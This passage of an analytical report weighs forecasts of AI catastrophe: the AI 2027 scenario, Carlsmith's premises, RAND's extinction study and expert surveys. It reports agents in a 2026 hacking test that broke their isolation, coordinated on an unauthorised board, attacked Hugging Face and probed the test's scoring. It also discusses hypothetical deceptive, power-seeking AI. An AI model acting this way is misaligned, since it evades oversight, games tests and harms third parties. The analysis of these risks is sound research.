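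2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2027.6

or the middle of 2027. At 60 per cent it would be early 2028. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out any decision by a government to slow it down.

The grading mostly covers the start of the first link, automated research, and none of the graded forecasts is about robots. The earliest testable forecast about robots may be in a footnote to the slowdown ending, which has several companies, such as Tesla, producing large fleets of robots by 2027. Tesla started its Optimus production line only in October 2026.

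Only one of the scenario's political predictions has been tested so far, and it missed. The scenario has China's leaders bring the country's AI research together in mid-2026 and concentrate its computing power in one place, but AI Futures Project found no sign that this had happened. The theft of the model, the committee's vote and the economic zones are all set in the future.

The grading also can't show whether a system like Agent-4 would have hostile goals. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked some statements about how chatbots misbehave, and noted a possible counterexample in "MechaHitler", an episode in which a chatbot produced extreme statements partly because users prompted it to. But flattering or insulting people is very different from secretly designing a successor. In the scenario, the AI comes to want power and resources for their own sake after learning that they are useful for its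 tasks. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team gave this particular outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

### Objections to the timeline

A review with the same title, Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, accepts that AI will soon be very good at programming but disputes how quickly the rest of the scenario would follow. One of its objections is to how the forecast extends METR's time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In the scenario's model, the horizon grows from four hours to two years and seven months during 2026 because the doublings keep getting faster. At the trend METR had reported at the time, a doubling every seven months, it would have grown to about 13 hours.

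AI Futures Project has since conceded much of this, acknowledging "huge weaknesses" in the method, including that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found an error in a graph published with the scenario. Actual progress was 66 per cent as fast as the graph showed, but 104 per cent as fast as their model should have predicted.

The group now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so the time left is

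months = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses are a twofold speed-up today, a doubling time of five months and a twentyfold speed-up for an automated coder, which together put the automated coder about 21 months away. The result depends heavily on the estimate of today's speed-up. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and starting from 1.2 would give about 33 months. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up in a survey, which would give about 13 months. METR thinks its figures are too low, and the group suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate theirs.

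Two other methods, one based on time horizons and one on revenue, gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds encouraging. But the agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Inference Magazine's more important objection is to how much automated programming would speed up AI research. In the scenario, a superhuman programmer makes research five times as fast. The reviewer expects between a 20 per cent gain and a tripling, because researchers already have more ideas than computing power to test them, and experiments can take weeks however quickly somebody writes the code. Alexander replies that better researchers would use the same computing power more efficiently, and that many small gains would compound. He adds that AI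 researchers who were asked about this mostly expected to work somewhat faster. Their answers support some acceleration but are weak evidence for a leap to superintelligence within a year. AI Futures Project later changed its model to allow for the time it takes to train a new system with improved algorithms, which made the predicted leap somewhat slower.

### Objections to the politics and the factories

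When Agent-5 promises victory over China, the American committee is "jubilant" and the President turns down a Chinese offer of a pause. Inference Magazine's reviewer finds this extremely unrealistic because nuclear powers know that a rival who expects to lose everything may attack first. A sudden advantage would therefore frighten them, and they would want to verify each other's abilities. He also thinks other countries would have much more influence than they do in the story.

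Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a happier ending in which people had more time to make AI safe, but couldn't find political assumptions for it that seemed realistic. The team's difficulty imagining cooperation isn't strong evidence that governments would find it impossible.

The 2026 comparison partly supports both sides. The leading American companies are closer together than the scenario assumed, so each has more reason to fear that a pause would put it behind. However, AI Futures Project estimates that China is about seven months behind, and the scenario's two-month gap depends on China's theft of an American model. With a seven-month lead, the United States could pause for a while and stay ahead if it stopped all its companies at once.

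The reviewer also quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who argued that presenting frightening outcomes as unavoidable makes them more likely. Lifland says the team wrote a second ending partly to avoid seeming certain of disaster.

On industry, the reviewer points out that past industrial revolutions mostly raised productivity by only 0.5 to 1 per cent a year. In the scenario, economic growth becomes about 30 times as fast within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend this partly with a calculation about Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which they think weighs well under a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year. They suggest that if a factory can make its own weight in cars in less than a year, a fully robotic economy might copy itself in that time. But the calculation leaves out the weight of the steelworks, mines, chip factories and power stations needed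 to make the cars. Binder's model includes those industries, so it is a better argument for a doubling time of about a year.

### The Hugging Face attack

The slowdown ending depends on keeping the copies of Agent-4 from coordinating. An incident in July 2026 suggests this could be hard. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

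This is good evidence that large numbers of AI agents can work together on something their developer did not want, but it is much weaker evidence for a takeover. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, which doesn't require seeking power or planning beyond the test. They controlled no factories or robots. Agent-4 would have to deceive its developers for years, whereas these agents were not very good at hiding. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

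The discovery is only partly reassuring, because a more capable system might have avoided such a conspicuous attack. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). This is relevant to the committee's vote because a company in a close race paused some training after a warning, though for much less time than OpenBrain needs in the slowdown ending to replace Agent-4 with a system it can trust.

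## How probable the scenarios are and how to judge the estimates

*AI 2027* names months and companies and gives a committee's votes. Each such detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to match events exactly. Some readers still took it as a forecast. On the AI Futures Project blog, one accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had only a year or two left. Kokotajlo replied that his median date for AGI had been 2028 and that Lifland's, as he remembered it, had been 2030 or 2032.

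### Why detail is convincing

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge otherwise, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination and social justice, to 142 students and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students seem to have judged how much Linda sounded like a feminist instead of how probable each answer was.

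Some of the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who was not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman gave 75 others the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57 per cent rated the narrower description as more likely. Training in statistics helped, but 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several courses still made the mistake.

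Their experiments on forecasts are closer to the robot scenarios. In 1982 they asked students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 2.2 per cent. Other students put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent. At a forecasting conference, a group made up mostly of professional analysts put the chance of a complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations at 0.14 per cent. A second group put the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47 per cent.

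The experiments can't show which of the two answers was closer to the truth. Mentioning the invasion may have reminded the analysts of a cause they had overlooked, in which case 0.14 per cent was too low. A scenario about AI can also remind readers of a cause they had overlooked. But anyone who thinks the *AI 2027* race ending is more likely than an AI takeover of any kind has at least one of the two estimates wrong, because that ending is one kind of AI takeover.

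Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make people underestimate the probability of an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A flash war could start with a flare, a faulty radar or a bad software update. Each story sounds far-fetched, so people who judge them one at a time may miss how likely it is that at least one will happen.

Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He contrasted a scenario in which human heroes fight off robot warriors with one in which humanity suddenly dies out and leaves no successor. The second would make a dull film but may be much more probable. Correcting for the bias could raise the total estimate of risk, because dull disasters would be judged more likely. Bostrom assumed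 that fiction has this influence and did not test it. If he was right, people probably worry too much about robot revolts compared with humans gradually losing influence, which is harder to dramatize.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario needs six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, even though each step is likely. Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot.

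| Assumption | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Six steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones | 26% |
| Six steps that each look 80% likely alone but share a cause | 41% |
| Three independent routes, each with a 26% chance | 60% |
| Twelve steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones | 7% |

The second row assumes that nobody knows whether reliable robot control is easy or hard, and that the odds are even. Each step has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding if control is easy and a 65 per cent chance if it is hard. The average is 80 per cent per step, but the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the probability that all six succeed is (0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) ÷ 2. The third row applies when a different chain of events could lead to the same disaster, since multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one chain gives the probability of that chain only.

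The last row shows how splitting a claim into many steps can push an estimate too low. Someone who divides each of the six steps into two equally likely halves should give each half 89 per cent. If they give each half 80 per cent instead, because that feels sensible for any step, the total falls from 26 to 7 per cent without any new evidence. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent each, Trump's chance came to about 2 per cent. Trump's nomination alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate strong enough to survive four stages would have had much better than even odds in the fifth.

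The estimate also depends on whether one lists the things that must go wrong for a disaster to happen or the things that must go right to prevent it. If humanity needed six things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, multiplying those chances would put the probability of disaster at 74 per cent.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplies probabilities to estimate the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, used the term to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction.

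| Premise, if the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith's first estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building it safely is much harder than building a version that would seek power but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
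| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent.

Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true, which deals with the problem of shared causes if the estimator can really imagine that world. This is difficult for the fifth premise, because AI systems have by then done a trillion dollars of damage, so people have had a clear warning but have also failed to make the systems safe. But the premises don't specify robots, drones or any other route to power, so they are much less prone to the conjunction fallacy than a story like *AI 2027*. The overall estimate leaves out coups by people and accidental wars.

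Reviewers of the report gave very different total probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to end in disaster, put the total above 77 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it at about 65 per cent. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million.

Multiplication magnifies such disagreements. If a reviewer gave all six premises the same probability, 96 per cent for each would produce a total close to Soares's, 61 per cent would produce Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, and just under 8 per cent would produce Thorstad's. Raising each probability from 61 to only 68 per cent would produce Carlsmith's own revised total. Another commenter pointed out that very low probabilities can be reasonable, since most possible events never happen. A third suggested being more hesitant to assign very low probabilities to premises than very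 high ones. That is good advice, because one tiny factor can make the whole product tiny, while one close to 100 per cent barely changes it.

Soares also objected that the structure treats catastrophe as needing many steps, when there may be many ways to reach it. The choice of six premises is also arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground but includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Multiplying that in as a seventh factor could only lower the total, unless one of the other six were raised to compensate.

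### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three RAND researchers asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

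The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out that AI could do so with engineered disease. It judged extreme heating a true extinction threat. However, it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

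Extinction is a very high bar, since a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* would rather ask people for the maximum number of humans an AI could kill. That question is more useful for a drone massacre or a flash war, which could be terrible without coming close to extinction.

RAND's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Evidence on any of these could serve as an indicator. The last is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency, so her count of the people AI depends on would help to track it. AI's control over physical systems would grow if it ran more factories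 and power stations, or if robots became common. RethinkX and another RAND paper both warn that a software update could turn ordinary robots into a threat, though the RAND paper predicts that the robots' benefits will outweigh the risks in most contexts. The objective would be the hardest to observe, because a capable system would have good reason to hide it.

All three extinction methods RAND studied take deliberate effort, so an AI would need the objective of causing human extinction to carry them out. But extinction requires no such objective in Critch's production web scenario, where people die because automated companies use up farmland and drinking water.

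Vermeer doubts that percentages help policymakers, and notes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent. But he argues that people shouldn't give up the benefits of AI to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". That judgement needs at least a rough probability, since a 10 per cent risk would justify much greater sacrifices than a one-in-a-million risk.

Some preparations are worth making however probable the scenarios are. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis began. Most of these measures would also help against an ordinary cyberattack.

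### What experts and superforecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000 and "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

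In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 15 per cent of those it invited replied. It asked different respondents different questions about extinction.

| Group | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
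| Tournament's AI experts | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI Impacts respondents | Future AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcomes | 10% |

The last two rows seem to show the same error as Tversky and Kahneman's flood example. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, yet the researchers asked about it gave the higher median. The averages were closer, at 16 and 19 per cent, but the 2022 survey had the same two medians. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely, even to people who work on AI.

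Their answers on automation were even more sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the 50 per cent date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. Both questions include physical work, so they are the closest thing in these surveys to a forecast of the robot economy. However, the 69-year gap between the answers makes either date poor evidence.

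The tournament's experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of discussion. Selection may explain part of the gap, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers. Superforecasters may also give more weight to how rarely predicted catastrophes have happened. Relying on past frequencies works well for elections and wars, but there is no record for machines more capable than people.

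A smaller project by the same institute, published in 2024, suggests that timing explains some of the remaining disagreement. For about eight weeks, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Both groups thought very powerful AI would probably exist by then. Their estimates were much closer for a much broader set of terrible outcomes over the next 1,000 years, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. The sceptics apparently expected the world to change more slowly, much as Lee does in his debate with Cotra.

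### How the forecasters have done

Both tournament groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, the superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts had put it at 8.6 per cent.

This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' slower timelines, but a weaker reason to adopt the experts' estimate of extinction, because that estimate also depends on whether capable AI would be hostile and whether people could stop it. In 2025, the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions on all subjects and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate. Participants whose short-term forecasts were more accurate did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction.

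The AI Impacts forecasts have been unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and could reasonably have changed some forecasts, but a 48-year shift in one year shows that the occupation forecast was imprecise.

### Scenarios without an estimate

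No forecasting panel seems to have published a probability for a mass killing by autonomous drones, an army of humanoid soldiers, a flash war, a collapse in wages, a collapse in demand or gradual disempowerment. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than 70 per cent of researchers said there should be substantial or extreme concern about rulers using AI to control their populations and about AI worsening inequality. These answers can't be read as probabilities, because people can worry a great deal about something unlikely.

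Other scenarios have only an individual's guess or an estimate of something broader. Davidson's 10 per cent covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, with or without robots. Cotra and Lee gave dates for self-sufficient AI but did not estimate the chance that it would turn on people. The grading of *AI 2027* measured how quickly its early forecasts were coming true, which is weak evidence of how probable either ending is.

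Forecasters could fill some of these gaps if somebody wrote questions with clear answers. One example is whether, before 2035, drones that choose their own targets will kill at least 1,000 civilians in a single day. Another is whether the typical wage will halve, after inflation, within a decade in which the economy doubles. Gradual disempowerment would be much harder to turn into such a question, because people who had lost their influence might still vote, own shares and attend board meetings.
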